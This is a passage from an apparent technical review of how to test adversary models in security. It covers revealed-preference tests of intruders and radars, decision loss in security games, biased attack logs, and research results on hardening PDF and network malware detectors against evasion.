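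Suppose an intruder can send stolen data out through web traffic or through DNS lookups. The detector's settings determine each channel's alert rate, which is the expected number of alerts per gigabyte. In the first week, the rate is 1 for web traffic and 2 for DNS, and the intruder sends 1 gigabyte by web and 2 by DNS. This produces 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 expected alerts. In the second week, the defender swaps the two rates, and the intruder sends 2 gigabytes by web and 1 by DNS, which again produces 5 expected alerts.

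In the first week, sending (2, 1) would have raised only 4 alerts. An intruder who wants more data could have sent that and a little extra, so choosing (1, 2) implies that the intruder strictly preferred it to (2, 1). In the second week, (1, 2) would have raised 4 alerts, so choosing (2, 1) implies the opposite preference. No utility function that increases with the amount of data can explain both choices.

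The general condition is called the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and it rules out circular preferences of this kind, including longer cycles through three or more choices. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, says that a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some increasing utility function explains all of them. Write p_t for the prices and x_t for the chosen amounts in week t. An equivalent condition is that there are numbers U_t, and positive numbers μ_t, such that for every pair of weeks s and t

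U_s ≤ U_t + μ_t · (p_t · x_s − p_t · x_t).

Here U_t is the utility of week t's choice, and μ_t is the value of a slightly larger budget that week. In the example, the two conditions are U₂ ≤ U₁ − μ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − μ₂. Adding them gives μ₁ + μ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because both numbers are positive. With more weeks, a linear program can check all the conditions quickly.

A yes-or-no test can reject a year of an intruder's choices because of one small mistake. According to the survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), the most common measure of how far choices depart from rationality is Afriat's efficiency index. To compute it, the analyst counts an alternative as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the intruder spent. The index is the largest e for which the contradiction disappears. In the example, each alternative cost 4 out of 5, so the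 index is 0.8, which means the choices make sense for an intruder who wastes up to 20% of the budget.

The index can also miss a violation of GARP. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) warns that it may equal 1 despite a violation if an alternative cost exactly as much as the chosen option. For example, suppose an intruder picks (1, 1) at prices (1, 1), when (2, 0) would have cost the same 2 alerts. The intruder then picks (2, 0) at prices (2, 1) for 4 alerts, when (1, 1) would have cost only 3. The second choice shows a strict preference for (2, 0), which was also available the first time, so the choices are contradictory. But any reduction in the first budget, however small, excludes (2, 0) and removes the contradiction, so the index is 1.

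A violation also doesn't prove that the intruder is irrational, because the test assumes that the intruder knew the prices. Suppose the intruder in the original example always worked from the settings in place before the last change. In the first week, the intruder would have believed that the prices were (2, 1), at which (1, 2) costs 4 and the alternative costs 5. In the second week, the believed prices and the costs of the two options would have been reversed. Each choice would have been sensible given the intruder's out-of-date information.

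### Testing an adversary's radar

*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2019) applies Afriat's theorem to a military adversary. A cognitive radar adapts its signal or its beam to what it is tracking, and an observer wants to know whether it does so by maximising some utility function. In one version of the test, the radar divides its time among several targets that the observer controls. The observer's manoeuvres set each target's price in the theorem, which depends on how precisely the radar can predict that target's position. The shares of the radar's time are the quantities it chooses, and its budget is a limit on the average precision over all the targets.

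In simulations with 50 sets of prices and two quantities to choose, radars that maximised various utility functions passed the test, while random responses failed it with high probability. When a radar passes, the theorem also gives a set of utility functions that could explain its behaviour. It doesn't identify a unique one, because any increasing transformation of a valid utility function also fits.

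Measurement errors can make a rational radar appear not to maximise utility. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest allowance Φ that, when added to each bracket in Afriat's inequalities, makes them solvable. They then simulate measurement errors to see how often errors alone could require an allowance that large. They reject utility maximisation if this happens less often than a chosen significance level, so the chance of wrongly rejecting it for a rational radar is at most that level.

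In the two-channel example, Φ is 1. If the investigators' estimates of the amounts sent have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 gigabytes, these errors would require an allowance of 1 or more only about 0.2% of the time, so the test rejects rational choice. With a standard deviation of 0.5 gigabytes, this would happen about half the time, and the same choices would pass. Because rationality is the null hypothesis, poor measurements make an adversary look more rational. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found the same in simulations, where random radars became hard to distinguish from rational ones as noise increased.

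Applying the test to intruders would require several assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), a more recent account of the radar test, devotes much of its argument to justifying the budget constraint. The theorem requires the radar to use its whole budget, but an intruder who stops after finding the right file has not used a whole budget of alerts. A network defender also does not usually know the prices as the intruder sees them.

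An adversary might also respond badly on purpose. Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave out radars that know about the test and try to confuse the observer. *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021) proposes a strategy that a radar can use to hide its utility function from such an observer.

### When a revealed-preference test has no power

The power of a test is the chance that it rejects a wrong model. If the detector's settings never change, the intruder has the same options every week, and every intruder who uses the whole budget passes. The same happens if every action uses twice as much of the budget in one week as in another, while the budget stays the same. Every option in the more restrictive week is then also available in the other week, but the other week's larger options are not available in the more restrictive one. A violation is possible only when the budgets cross,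 so that in each of two weeks the intruder has an option that is missing in the other.

*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the usual benchmark for power to Becker's 1962 work on consumers who choose at random. Bronars later used this benchmark to measure how often revealed preference tests detect violations. In the two-channel example, a random intruder would be equally likely to choose any combination that uses all 5 alerts. A violation occurs only if each week's choice falls in the third of that week's options that would also have been within budget in the other week. The chance of this is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so a random intruder passes eight times out of nine. A pass in this test would therefore mean very little, although a violation would be informative.

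Adding more kinds of choice makes the problem worse. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that, with a fixed number of observations and enough variation in relative prices, the share of possible choices that satisfy GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. A violation requires spending concentrated on goods that are relatively cheap in another period, and with many goods, almost all ways of dividing a budget spread it too thinly to produce one.

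In simulations with price variation taken from the grocery purchases of 2,100 Denver-area households, over 90% of random choices passed the test with 10 observations once there were nine goods. With 50 observations and 20 goods, 95% still passed. A defender whose detector has 30 features could therefore be using a test that almost any intruder would pass.

Crawford and Tian also tried to restore the test's power. With 24 goods and 10 observations, 99.96% of random choices passed. When they assumed that preferences within each of six groups of four goods did not depend on the other groups, at most about 7% passed. This works only if the assumption is true, and a violation might then mean that the grouping is wrong. The choice of prices also affects the test's power. One well-known experimental design adjusts each new budget so that the person's last choice is just affordable. With 10 goods,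 97% of random choices passed under this design, compared with 77% when the budgets were drawn independently. Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead use simulated responses to search for the prices that are least likely to let a radar that responds at random pass.

### What a wrong model costs the defender

A defender uses an adversary model to choose a defence, so another way to judge the model is by its decision loss. This is the defender's expected loss when acting on the model, minus the lowest loss possible against the real attackers. A model that predicts badly may still have a small decision loss.

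For example, the test rejected the Nash equilibrium, in which the defender flags 75% of high-rate traffic. Suppose that attackers instead follow the last model in the table, with λ = 2/3 and a detection cost of 3, and that the rest of the game is unchanged. Flagging 75% loses the defender 0.64 per record. The best policy, flagging about 97%, would lose 0.62, so the decision loss is only 0.02. Now suppose that a high-rate attack does 20 units of damage instead of 5. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender still flags 75% and the predicted share is still 40%. But flagging 75% now loses 2.51 per record, compared with 2.12 for flagging all high-rate traffic. The decision loss is 0.39, about 20 times as large as before, even though the prediction error is the same.

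*End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three targets and one guard. The targets are equally valuable to the defender but worth 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to the attacker. The best defence is to guard each of the first two half the time. A defender who estimates the attacker's values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would choose this same defence, although the estimates are far off. With much closer estimates of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, the defender would move some protection to the third target, and attacks would succeed 53% of the time instead of 50%.

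The example depends on how the attacker breaks ties. When the first two targets are each guarded half the time, all three targets are worth 0.2 to the attacker, and the calculation assumes that the attacker picks one of the first two. An attacker who picked the third, which is unguarded, would always succeed. The closer estimates avoid this risk because they lead to a defence under which the attacker strictly prefers one of the first two targets.

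Perrault and colleagues compared two ways to train a model of the attacker. The standard method trains the model to predict attacks as accurately as possible, and the defender then chooses the best defence against it. The alternative trains the model directly to improve the result of that defence. They tested both on records of people playing attackers in 88 games, half with 8 targets and half with 24. The alternative's held-out prediction error, measured by likelihood, was 2% to 20% higher, but it generally led to better defences. The improvement was statistically significant with 24 targets and borderline with 8. In simulations, the alternative made larger errors on unimportant targets and smaller ones on the targets that mattered most to the defender.

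They used a quantal response model fitted to the recorded attacks to calculate how attackers would respond to the new defences, rather than testing the defences on people. The comparison therefore assumes that this kind of model describes how people react to a change in defence. In simulations with more training data, the standard approach did as well as the alternative, so the alternative helps most when data are scarce.

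Ford, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Beware the Soothsayer*, tested whether models that predict human attackers better also produce better defences against them. In simple games where attackers choose one target, a model's accuracy and the performance of its defence were strongly correlated. In games where attackers choose a path through a network, the correlation was extremely weak, even though the models had enough data for their accuracy to level off. An intruder moving between computers is more like an attacker choosing a path than one choosing a single target, so a defender should not assume that the most accurate model will give the best defence. Decision loss also does not show whether a defence would hold against attacks that the model left out.

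### Attacks that the detector never recorded

All these tests can mislead if the data omit some attacks. In the two-rate game, the defender flags 75% of high-rate traffic and no low-rate traffic, so a log of correct alerts contains only high-rate attacks, whatever their true share. A test that compared this log with the Nash prediction of 40% would reject the prediction even if it were accurate.

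If a is the true share of high-rate attacks, and the detector records high-rate and low-rate attacks with probabilities r_H and r_L, the expected share in the log is

a · r_H / (a · r_H + (1 − a) · r_L).

When r_L is zero, this equals 1 for any a above zero, so more data cannot help distinguish between those values of a. Suppose instead that analysts also inspect a random 5% of low-rate traffic and recognise every attack they inspect. If 400 of 1,000 attacks were high-rate, the log would contain about 300 high-rate and 30 low-rate attacks. A defender should then compare the high-rate share in the log with 91%, not with the 40% share among all attacks.

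The defender can also work backwards by dividing each count by its recording probability. This gives 300/0.75 = 400 high-rate attacks and 30/0.05 = 600 low-rate ones, and recovers the 40%. The estimate is sensitive to the small count of low-rate attacks. By chance, the inspections could easily have found 25 or 35 instead of 30, which would have changed the estimated share to 44% or 36%. The correction fails if the analysts miss some of the attacks they inspect, or if intruders hide low-rate attacks where nobody looks.

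The wildlife records have the same problem. Sinha and colleagues note that the park had too few rangers to patrol every area all the time, so some poaching went unrecorded. The researchers also had to estimate the rangers' strategy from patrol records. A model fitted to such data may partly describe where the rangers went rather than where the poachers went.

### Attacks under only one defence

A complete log can still fit a wrong model if it covers only one detector setting. For example, a static model in which 60% of attackers choose the high rate, whatever the defender does, fits the 30 high-rate choices out of 50 perfectly. It implies that the defender should flag all high-rate traffic and expect to lose 0.60 per record. But attackers who always choose the best response could also have produced those data, because both rates are equally good for them when the defender flags 75% of high-rate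 traffic. If the defender flagged all of it, these attackers would all switch to the low rate, and the defender would lose 0.72 per record, more than before the change.

Sinha and colleagues use this problem to explain why good predictions sometimes lead to poor defences. In their extreme example, every recorded attack occurred under a single defence. A learning algorithm can then predict held-out attacks very accurately without learning anything about how attackers would respond to any other defence. Their guarantee for the defender's payoff requires data from defences close to the best one and close to the one chosen using the model. Since nobody knows in advance which defence is best, they advise collecting attacks against many different defences instead of many attacks against a few.

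Ford and colleagues' results also suggest this. They compared two training sets of the same size and found that accuracy was a better guide to performance with the set that gave attackers more choice.

Analysts should hold out data in a way that matches how they will use the model. A random split of the attacks puts the same detector settings in both the training and test sets, so it tests only whether the model can predict more attacks under settings it has already seen. Holding out every attack under one setting tests whether the model can predict how attackers respond when the setting changes. In their online experiments, Sinha and colleagues trained their models on 11 of 16 defences and tested them on the other five.

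Suppose the defender in the two-rate game has a second sample of 50 attacks, recorded while flagging only 25% of high-rate traffic, and 41 of them are high-rate. The static model still predicts 60%, which gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 11.2 and a p-value below 0.001. The quantal response model with λ = 2/3 predicts 82%, the observed share. The other quantal response model predicts 88%, and the test cannot reject it. A third sample taken while flagging all high-rate traffic could separate these two models, since they predict 50% and 27% respectively. If 25 of 50 attacks in that sample were high-rate, the statistic for the 27% prediction would be 12, enough to reject it.

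Such experiments can increase the defender's loss while they last. If attackers follow the model with λ = 2/3, flagging only 25% of high-rate traffic raises the loss from 0.64 to 0.81 per record. Flagging all of it lowers the loss slightly, to 0.62, so a defender would do better to try that setting first.

### Weak baselines, campaigns and deception

A model's score means little without a baseline, and some baselines are too easy to beat. Sinha and colleagues report that random guessing had an error of 6.3 in predicting which areas of the park poachers would attack, compared with 2.81 for their simpler quantal response model trained on the same amount of data. Since poachers go where the animals are, almost any model that used animal numbers might beat random guessing. A harder baseline would be each area's share of last year's attacks. For an intrusion detector, the equivalent is the static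 model with the previous month's share. A model of adaptive attackers should beat the static model when the defence changes, because its purpose is to predict how attackers respond to such changes.

Analysts can also overstate how much data they have. The test that rejected the Nash equilibrium treated the 50 attacks as 50 independent choices. If they came from ten campaigns, each consisting of five identical attacks by one group, there were only ten choices, six of them high-rate. The correct statistic is then 1.6 instead of 8.1, and p is about 0.2 instead of 0.004. Analysts should therefore count campaigns instead of attacks. They should also keep each campaign's attacks together when they hold out data, since a model fitted to four of them can easily predict the fifth. Both steps require analysts to work out which attacks belong to the same campaign, which intruders often try to hide.

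Some intruders may choose their attacks to mislead the defender. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, study a defender who learns about an attacker over repeated attacks, and point out that a clever attacker can manipulate the attack data to influence what the defender learns. An intruder who could profit from high-rate attacks might use only low-rate ones for several months, until the defender decided that flagging high-rate traffic was not worth the false alarms. A model of a cautious intruder would pass every test on those months of data, including tests on held-out attacks, but would fail as soon as the defender relied on it.

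## Does a defence built on the model hold against realizable attacks?

A defender can test an adversary model without attack logs. The defender trains a detector to resist the modelled attacker, attacks it with a program that alters real files or traffic, and checks whether the detector still works. Tong, Li, Vorobeychik and colleagues applied this test to detectors of malicious PDF files in *Hardening Classifiers against Evasion* (2017). They extended the study in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2019). They pointed out that nearly all methods for building evasion-resistant detectors relied on feature-space attacks, and that nobody had checked whether those attacks represented real ones well enough.

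### Training against a proxy

Write h for a detector, D for a set of labelled examples, and O(h; D) for the altered attacks that some method of attack produces against h. The defender wants the detector that works best after the attacker has responded:

max over h of u(h; O(h; D)),

where u measures what the defender cares about, such as accuracy on the altered attacks. This is a Stackelberg game, with the detector as the defender's commitment. The formula does not depend on how the attack works, so O can be a feature-space model or a program that edits files.

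Tong and colleagues validate a feature-space model by using it as a proxy for a realizable attack. They train one detector against the proxy and another against the realizable attack, then run the realizable attack on both. If the proxy-trained detector does about as well as the other, the proxy is good enough for training. Without the second detector, a poor result would be hard to interpret, because it might only mean that no detector using those features could resist the attack. Like decision loss, this comparison measures a model by the defence it produces.

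Few detectors have a structure that allows an exact solution, so Tong and colleagues use iterative retraining:

1. Train a detector on the original data.
2. Run the attack on malicious training examples and record the features of the altered versions.
3. Add these to the training data, labelled as malicious, and retrain the detector.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack finds no new evasions or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

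For the detector that limits copying speed, each round would lower the threshold and make the modelled intruder slow down again. By the time the intruder could no longer evade detection, the detector might also be flagging many ordinary users.

### The modelled attacker's costs

In the feature-space model, the attacker starts with the features x_M of a malicious file and looks for the features x that minimise

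Q(x) = f(x) + w · Σ (xᵢ − x_M,ᵢ)².

Here f(x) is the detector's score, which is lower for files that look harmless, and w is the weight on changes. For yes-or-no features, the sum is the number of features changed. With w = 0.005, a change is worthwhile if it lowers the score by more than 0.005, so a smaller w means a stronger attacker. To find a good x, the search changes one randomly chosen feature at a time and keeps any change that lowers Q. It stops when no single change helps, then restarts from other random points.

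This attacker's cost function does not account for what each feature does, so it assigns the same cost to deleting the script that carries out the attack as to adding an author's name.

### Results for four PDF detectors

Tong and colleagues tested four detectors. SL2013 and its successor Hidost use the structure of a PDF, which is how the objects inside the file refer to one another. SL2013 has 6,087 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the file contains a particular path through that structure. Hidost merges similar paths, which reduces the number of features to 961. The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords appear. One version uses the features' values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

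The realizable attack was EvadeML, a program by Xu, Qi and Evans that searches for ways to edit a malicious PDF so that the detector scores it lower. It runs each edited file in a sandbox, an isolated computer monitored for malicious behaviour, to check that the file still does harm.

The files came from a public archive posted in 2013. Training used 5,586 malicious and 4,476 harmless files, and a separate test set had 5,276 malicious and 4,459 harmless ones. For retraining with EvadeML, Tong and colleagues used only 40 malicious files as starting points, or seeds, partly to save time and partly because most real attackers do not adapt. They measured robustness as the percentage of 100 other seeds for which EvadeML failed to produce a working file that evaded the detector.

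| Detector | Original | Trained on the feature-space model | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | No retraining needed |

The feature-space model was a poor proxy for realizable attacks on the two structure-based detectors. Building the defence on it made both detectors much more robust, but left robustness 34 points below what was achievable for SL2013 and 28 points below for Hidost. Strengthening the modelled attacker by reducing w from 0.05 to 0.005 made SL2013 only slightly more robust. The same kind of model was good enough for PDFRate. With 100 seeds, a result near 62% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the gaps for SL2013 and Hidost are real, but the differences between 96%, 98% and 100% could be chance.

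The choice of features mattered as much as the training. Hidost was designed partly to fix SL2013's weaknesses, but it was easier to evade than SL2013. Replacing PDFRate's numeric features with yes-or-no values raised its robustness from 2% to 100% without any retraining. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues more generally that designers should deal with evasion when they choose how to turn a file into features.

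The percentages describe how these detectors, which date from 2012 to 2016, did against one attack program, so they are not estimates of how well a current product would do.

### What the training cost in false alarms

Retraining on EvadeML barely affected how well the detectors handled ordinary files. Training on the feature-space model did more harm, though most of it doesn't show in the usual summary figure, the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one. It stayed above 99% for SL2013 and Hidost and fell slightly below 99% for the numerical PDFRate. But it averages over all false alarm rates, including ones far too high to use. At false alarm rates below 1%, Hidost's detection rate dropped noticeably. The numerical PDFRate became 100% robust, but its detection rate dropped sharply at false alarm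 rates below 1.5%, a considerable drawback for anyone who needs few false alarms.

Some later evaluations set a false alarm limit before testing detectors against attacks. The Android malware competition described in *DeepTrust* (2025) admits only detectors that flag at most 1% of harmless apps, then tests them against feature-space and realizable attacks in separate tracks.

### Conserved features

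To supply that information, Tong and colleagues looked for conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the attack. Their definition covers only yes-or-no features, which for a PDF usually record whether some object is present.

To find these features, they deleted each object from a malicious file in turn and ran what was left in the sandbox. If the malicious behaviour stopped, they replaced the object with a harmless one and ran the file again. If the behaviour was still missing, they counted the corresponding feature as conserved for that file. An object that is essential in one file may be dispensable in another, so they combined the results across files. They dropped a feature if it was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was essential in, along with any features that depended on it.

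This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. About half of them indicate that a PDF contains JavaScript code. Others indicate basic parts of a PDF, such as its pages, which harmless files also have.

Statistical feature selection misses many of these because it looks for features that distinguish malicious from harmless files in past data. Many malicious PDFs have no author's name, for example, because their makers did not bother to add one. The missing name is a useful clue, but an attacker can add a name in seconds. The presence of pages does not help distinguish malicious files from harmless ones, but removing the pages can break the attack.

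Tong and colleagues tested this by reducing SL2013 to eight features with a standard statistical method. Only three of the eight were conserved features, and the resulting detector was easy to evade. To include all the conserved features, the method had to keep 510 features for SL2013, 154 for Hidost and 83 of PDFRate's 135.

A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack but was not accurate enough on ordinary files. A detector that flagged every PDF containing JavaScript also resisted EvadeML, but it raised false alarms on 4% of harmless files and missed 14% of malicious ones. At the same false alarm rate, the detector with eight features missed 11% of malicious files. An organisation that receives 10,000 harmless PDFs a day would get about 400 false alarms a day from either detector.

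### The refined model

Conserved features are more useful as a constraint on the modelled attacker. If S is the set of conserved features, the attacker now minimises the same Q(x), subject to

xᵢ = x_M,ᵢ for every i in S.

The attacker can still change any other feature, even into combinations no real file could have. Even so, training against this refined model instead of the original raised SL2013's robustness from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%. The yes-or-no version of PDFRate stayed at 100%.

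The refinement also recovered most of the lost accuracy on ordinary files. The area under the ROC curve was above 99.9% for SL2013 and PDFRate and about 99.8% for Hidost. At the lowest false alarm rates, Hidost still did worse than the version trained on EvadeML.

A weaker modelled attacker produces a stronger detector, probably because an unrestricted attacker deletes whatever makes a file look malicious, including the parts that do the harm. Retraining then adds many examples that are labelled malicious but no longer contain anything malicious. The detector learns to flag files that resemble harmless ones, and learns less about the altered files that an attacker could actually send. A network detector would have the same problem if its designer modelled a data thief who could reduce the bytes sent to zero.

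Tong and colleagues also tried a shortcut in which the modelled attacker could change any feature except the four JavaScript ones, which an expert would probably choose to hold fixed. SL2013's robustness rose to 100%, higher than with the full set. Hidost's reached only 53%, lower than with no constraint, although the same four features were fixed in both detectors. Tong and colleagues do not explain the difference. A defender who relied on expert judgement would therefore still need to test the resulting detector against a realizable attack.

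### Attacks that the detectors had not seen

So far, the detectors trained on EvadeML have had an advantage, because the test used the same program with the same settings. To see whether their robustness was more general, Tong and colleagues ran five other attacks:

- Mimicry makes a malicious file resemble a harmless one.
- Mimicry+ is a strengthened version of Mimicry.
- MalGAN uses a neural network to choose which harmless features to add.
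- Reverse mimicry hides malicious code in a harmless file.
- A custom attack exploits a flaw in how the copy of PDFRate used in the study reads files.

The ranking largely reversed under other attacks. Against MalGAN, most of the detectors that EvadeML could no longer beat had 0% robustness, while all three detectors trained on the refined model had 100%. Mimicry+ evaded most of the defences of the numerical PDFRate trained on EvadeML, but not the versions of PDFRate trained in feature space. The custom attack reduced the EvadeML-trained version's robustness to 30% and completely defeated a detector that used only conserved features. The binary PDFRate trained on the refined model still had 98% robustness, even though the attack hid the features that the model treated as fixed.

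Reverse mimicry was harder to stop. It defeated most of the EvadeML-trained detectors and, in a substantial share of cases, evaded those using only conserved features, by placing the malicious script in places that SL2013 and Hidost do not examine. Training on the refined model gave better protection than using conserved features alone, by nearly 20 points for Hidost. But Tong and colleagues concluded that structure-based detectors may be inherently difficult to harden.

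Two details weaken the comparison. MalGAN produced altered features, and the researchers did not build the corresponding PDFs. They counted the attack as realizable because it only adds features, which an attacker could do by adding objects to a file. Also, the yes-or-no PDFRate in the "trained on EvadeML" group was the original detector, since EvadeML had never evaded it. The results for SL2013, Hidost and the numerical PDFRate are better evidence that training on one attack program can leave a detector exposed to others.

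EvadeML's search method may explain this. It saves sequences of edits that have worked and reuses them on other files, so its evasions are probably similar to one another. Retraining on them fixes a few weaknesses thoroughly. The feature-space search starts from random points and can change almost any feature, so it explores more of the detector's weaknesses, including some that an attacker could not exploit with a real file.

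### Later comparisons

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, made a similar comparison on botnet traffic, which comes from computers that an attacker controls remotely. Their unrealistic attack was projected gradient descent, which takes little compute and which elShehaby and Matrawy also tested. Their more realistic attack, FENCE, keeps related features consistent with one another.

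On data from three botnets, the original detectors caught 0%, 85% and 71% of the attacks altered by FENCE. Training on either FENCE or the unrealistic attack raised all three figures to 100%, and training on the unrealistic attack did less damage to performance on ordinary traffic. These results seem to contradict the PDF results, but the test was easier because FENCE changes features. Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack on botnet detectors that altered traffic directly. One of the three original detectors also had an area under the ROC curve of only 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Catching 100% of altered attacks means little if a detector flags nearly everything.

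The same study found the opposite for Windows malware. The original detector caught 76.3% of malicious programs altered by a realizable attack. Training on that attack raised the figure to 95.2%, but training on projected gradient descent raised it only to 76.8%. Training on four times as many unrealistic examples did not help. Neither did training on a feature-space attack constrained by known rules about program files, so constraints like those in the refined PDF model are not always sufficient.

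To explain the difference, Dyrmishi and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the directions in which the attacks moved each example's features. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97 for the botnet attacks and 0.39 for the malware attacks. Both botnet attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, a count of bytes sent. The malware attacks mostly changed different features, and the realizable one moved them much further. The other malware attack is appealing because it is faster, taking 0.002 seconds per example compared with 45 seconds for the realizable one.

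*Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) came closer to intrusion detection by altering sequences of packets. The classifiers identify VPN traffic, recognise mobile apps and estimate the quality of video calls. The program, PANTS, first finds a promising change in the features, then uses a constraint solver to look for a packet sequence that produces as much of that change as possible within stated limits on delay, padding and extra packets.

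On the app classifiers, adding feature-space examples to the training data did not improve robustness. Replacing the original examples with altered ones throughout training improved it but made the classifiers less accurate on ordinary traffic. Adding examples from PANTS improved robustness with little or no loss of accuracy.

Jin and Apostolaki also tested whether the defence generalises to two other attacks that alter packets, Amoeba and BAP. The table gives the average improvement in robustness.

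| Trained on | Attacked by PANTS | Attacked by Amoeba | Attacked by BAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANTS | 58% | 50% | 51% |
| Amoeba | 21% | 37% | 8% |

As in the PDF study, training on one realizable attack, Amoeba, gave limited protection against others. Jin and Apostolaki suggest that Amoeba may keep exploiting one weakness instead of finding new ones. But training on PANTS, which also produces realizable attacks, worked well against all three attacks, and even helped against simulated attackers with twice the allowance for delay, padding and extra packets. The PDF results therefore do not show that, as a rule, feature-space training generalises better than realizable training.

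Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found that training a detector on feature-space attacks did not reliably protect it against realizable ones, or the reverse. They studied a Windows malware detector that its operators update each month, using malware from 2024 and false alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Against the original detector, a feature-space attack succeeded every time and a realizable attack 13% of the time. Training on the feature-space attack cut its success rate to as little as 3.2%, but gave no consistent protection against the realizable attack. Training on the realizable attack cut its success rate to about 5%, but the feature-space attack still succeeded every time.

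Even within feature space, a version trained against small changes let through about 70% of attacks when the changes were four times as large, compared with 2% to 5% at the size used in training. Li and colleagues attribute the defence's failure against realizable attacks to the shape of the changes. The detector converts each program into an image, and the feature-space attack slightly alters every pixel, while the realizable attack alters a few small areas.

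### Realism and usefulness

These results suggest that an unrealistic model can still be useful for training. The refined PDF model allows impossible files, yet training on it protected detectors against attacks that defeated detectors trained with EvadeML. The files that EvadeML produced were all real, but they covered too few of the ways to evade a detector. Protection seems to depend on whether the training examples include the kinds of changes that later attackers will make. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of Android malware detectors, supports this. It found that training on a more varied set of altered apps gave better protection against an attacker that the detector had not seen.

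Nobody can measure this overlap for an attacker who has not yet appeared. A defender can approximate the test by holding out an entire attack method from training, just as an analyst might hold out every attack recorded under one detector setting. If a detector trained on three attack programs fails against a fourth, the defender has little reason to expect it to resist a fifth.

### How far the results apply to intrusion detectors

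An attacker who writes a malicious PDF controls the whole file, but an intruder on a network controls only part of the traffic. Conserved features are also harder to define for traffic, because most of its features are numbers. The data thief's byte count only has to stay above a minimum, so the equality in the refined model would have to become an inequality. Tong and colleagues left numerical features for future work.

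Recent studies of intrusion detectors cover only parts of the comparison. *A Defensive Framework Against Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes training on random changes to features an attacker can alter, within the rules of network protocols. This resembles the refined PDF model, but it still changes features. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) reports that feature-space defences struggle against altered traffic, because a small change in traffic can cause a large change in features. It recommends training on altered packets. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (November 2026) keeps eight derived features consistent with the others, but it evaluates no defences and acknowledges that attacks on real traffic would be a stronger test.

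The PDF study also tested only one defence, iterative retraining, which Tong and colleagues chose because it was the only one that worked with all their detectors and attacks. A method designed for a particular detector might have narrowed the gap between the feature-space model and EvadeML. The refined model and the test also both relied on the sandbox, which was used to determine which features were conserved and whether an altered file still counted as malicious. Any behaviour the sandbox failed to detect would therefore affect both.

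Finally, EvadeML is a program and may not behave like the people who write malware. It can try up to 960 versions of a file and see the detector's score for each. Few intruders could do that against a network detector, and a person might give up after ten attempts. However, EvadeML makes only three kinds of edit, and a person might think of others.

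## What do experiments with human attackers show?

Researchers have studied how long people keep trying to evade a detector and what they learn from each failure. They studied two groups, members of the public paid to get messages past a spam filter and professional red-teamers attacking simulated company networks. Tests with a program such as EvadeML cannot show how persistent people would be or what they would learn.

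### Evading an email filter

In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) ran what they describe as the first such study of a learned spam filter. They recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks. The participants did 482 tasks in total, one or two each. Sandia helped fund the study.

In each task, the participant saw a spam or phishing email and had 20 attempts to rewrite it to pass a hidden filter. The filter used 500 words as its features and was about 91% accurate on ordinary test data. After each attempt, participants learned whether the filter had blocked their message and, if not, its score. The score was 100 · e^(−1.5c), where c measured the message's distance from the original, so messages that passed with fewer changes scored higher. Participants earned between $1 and $5 per task, depending on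 their best score.

Ke and colleagues randomly varied the filter's reliability and the scoring rule. In some tasks, the filter reversed its answer 10% of the time. One scoring rule penalised every changed word, while the other did not penalise replacing a word with a synonym or a slight misspelling. Nobody told the participants about the reversed answers or the scoring rule.

Participants averaged 26.87 without noise and 20.29 with it, on a scale where each task's worst submission scores 10 and its best scores 100. The difference was statistically significant. The filter blocked 77% of submissions without noise and 82% with it.

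The reversals alone cannot explain that rise, because they would have lowered the share. If participants had written equally good messages in both conditions, the noisy filter would have blocked

0.77 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.1 = 0.716,

or about 72%. For the noisy filter to block 82%, about 90% of the messages must have been ones that it would have blocked without noise. Participants therefore wrote messages that were much worse at evading the filter.

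The game models discussed earlier recommend random detection because of how it affects an attacker who knows the probabilities. In this experiment, noise worked by making feedback unreliable for people who did not know about it. An informed participant could have exploited the noise by resending the same email. Under the published rules, an unchanged copy of the original has a distance of zero and scores 100 if it passes. Sending a blocked email 20 times would have given an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one copy got through. The result is therefore evidence about attackers who have not worked out that the filter is random.

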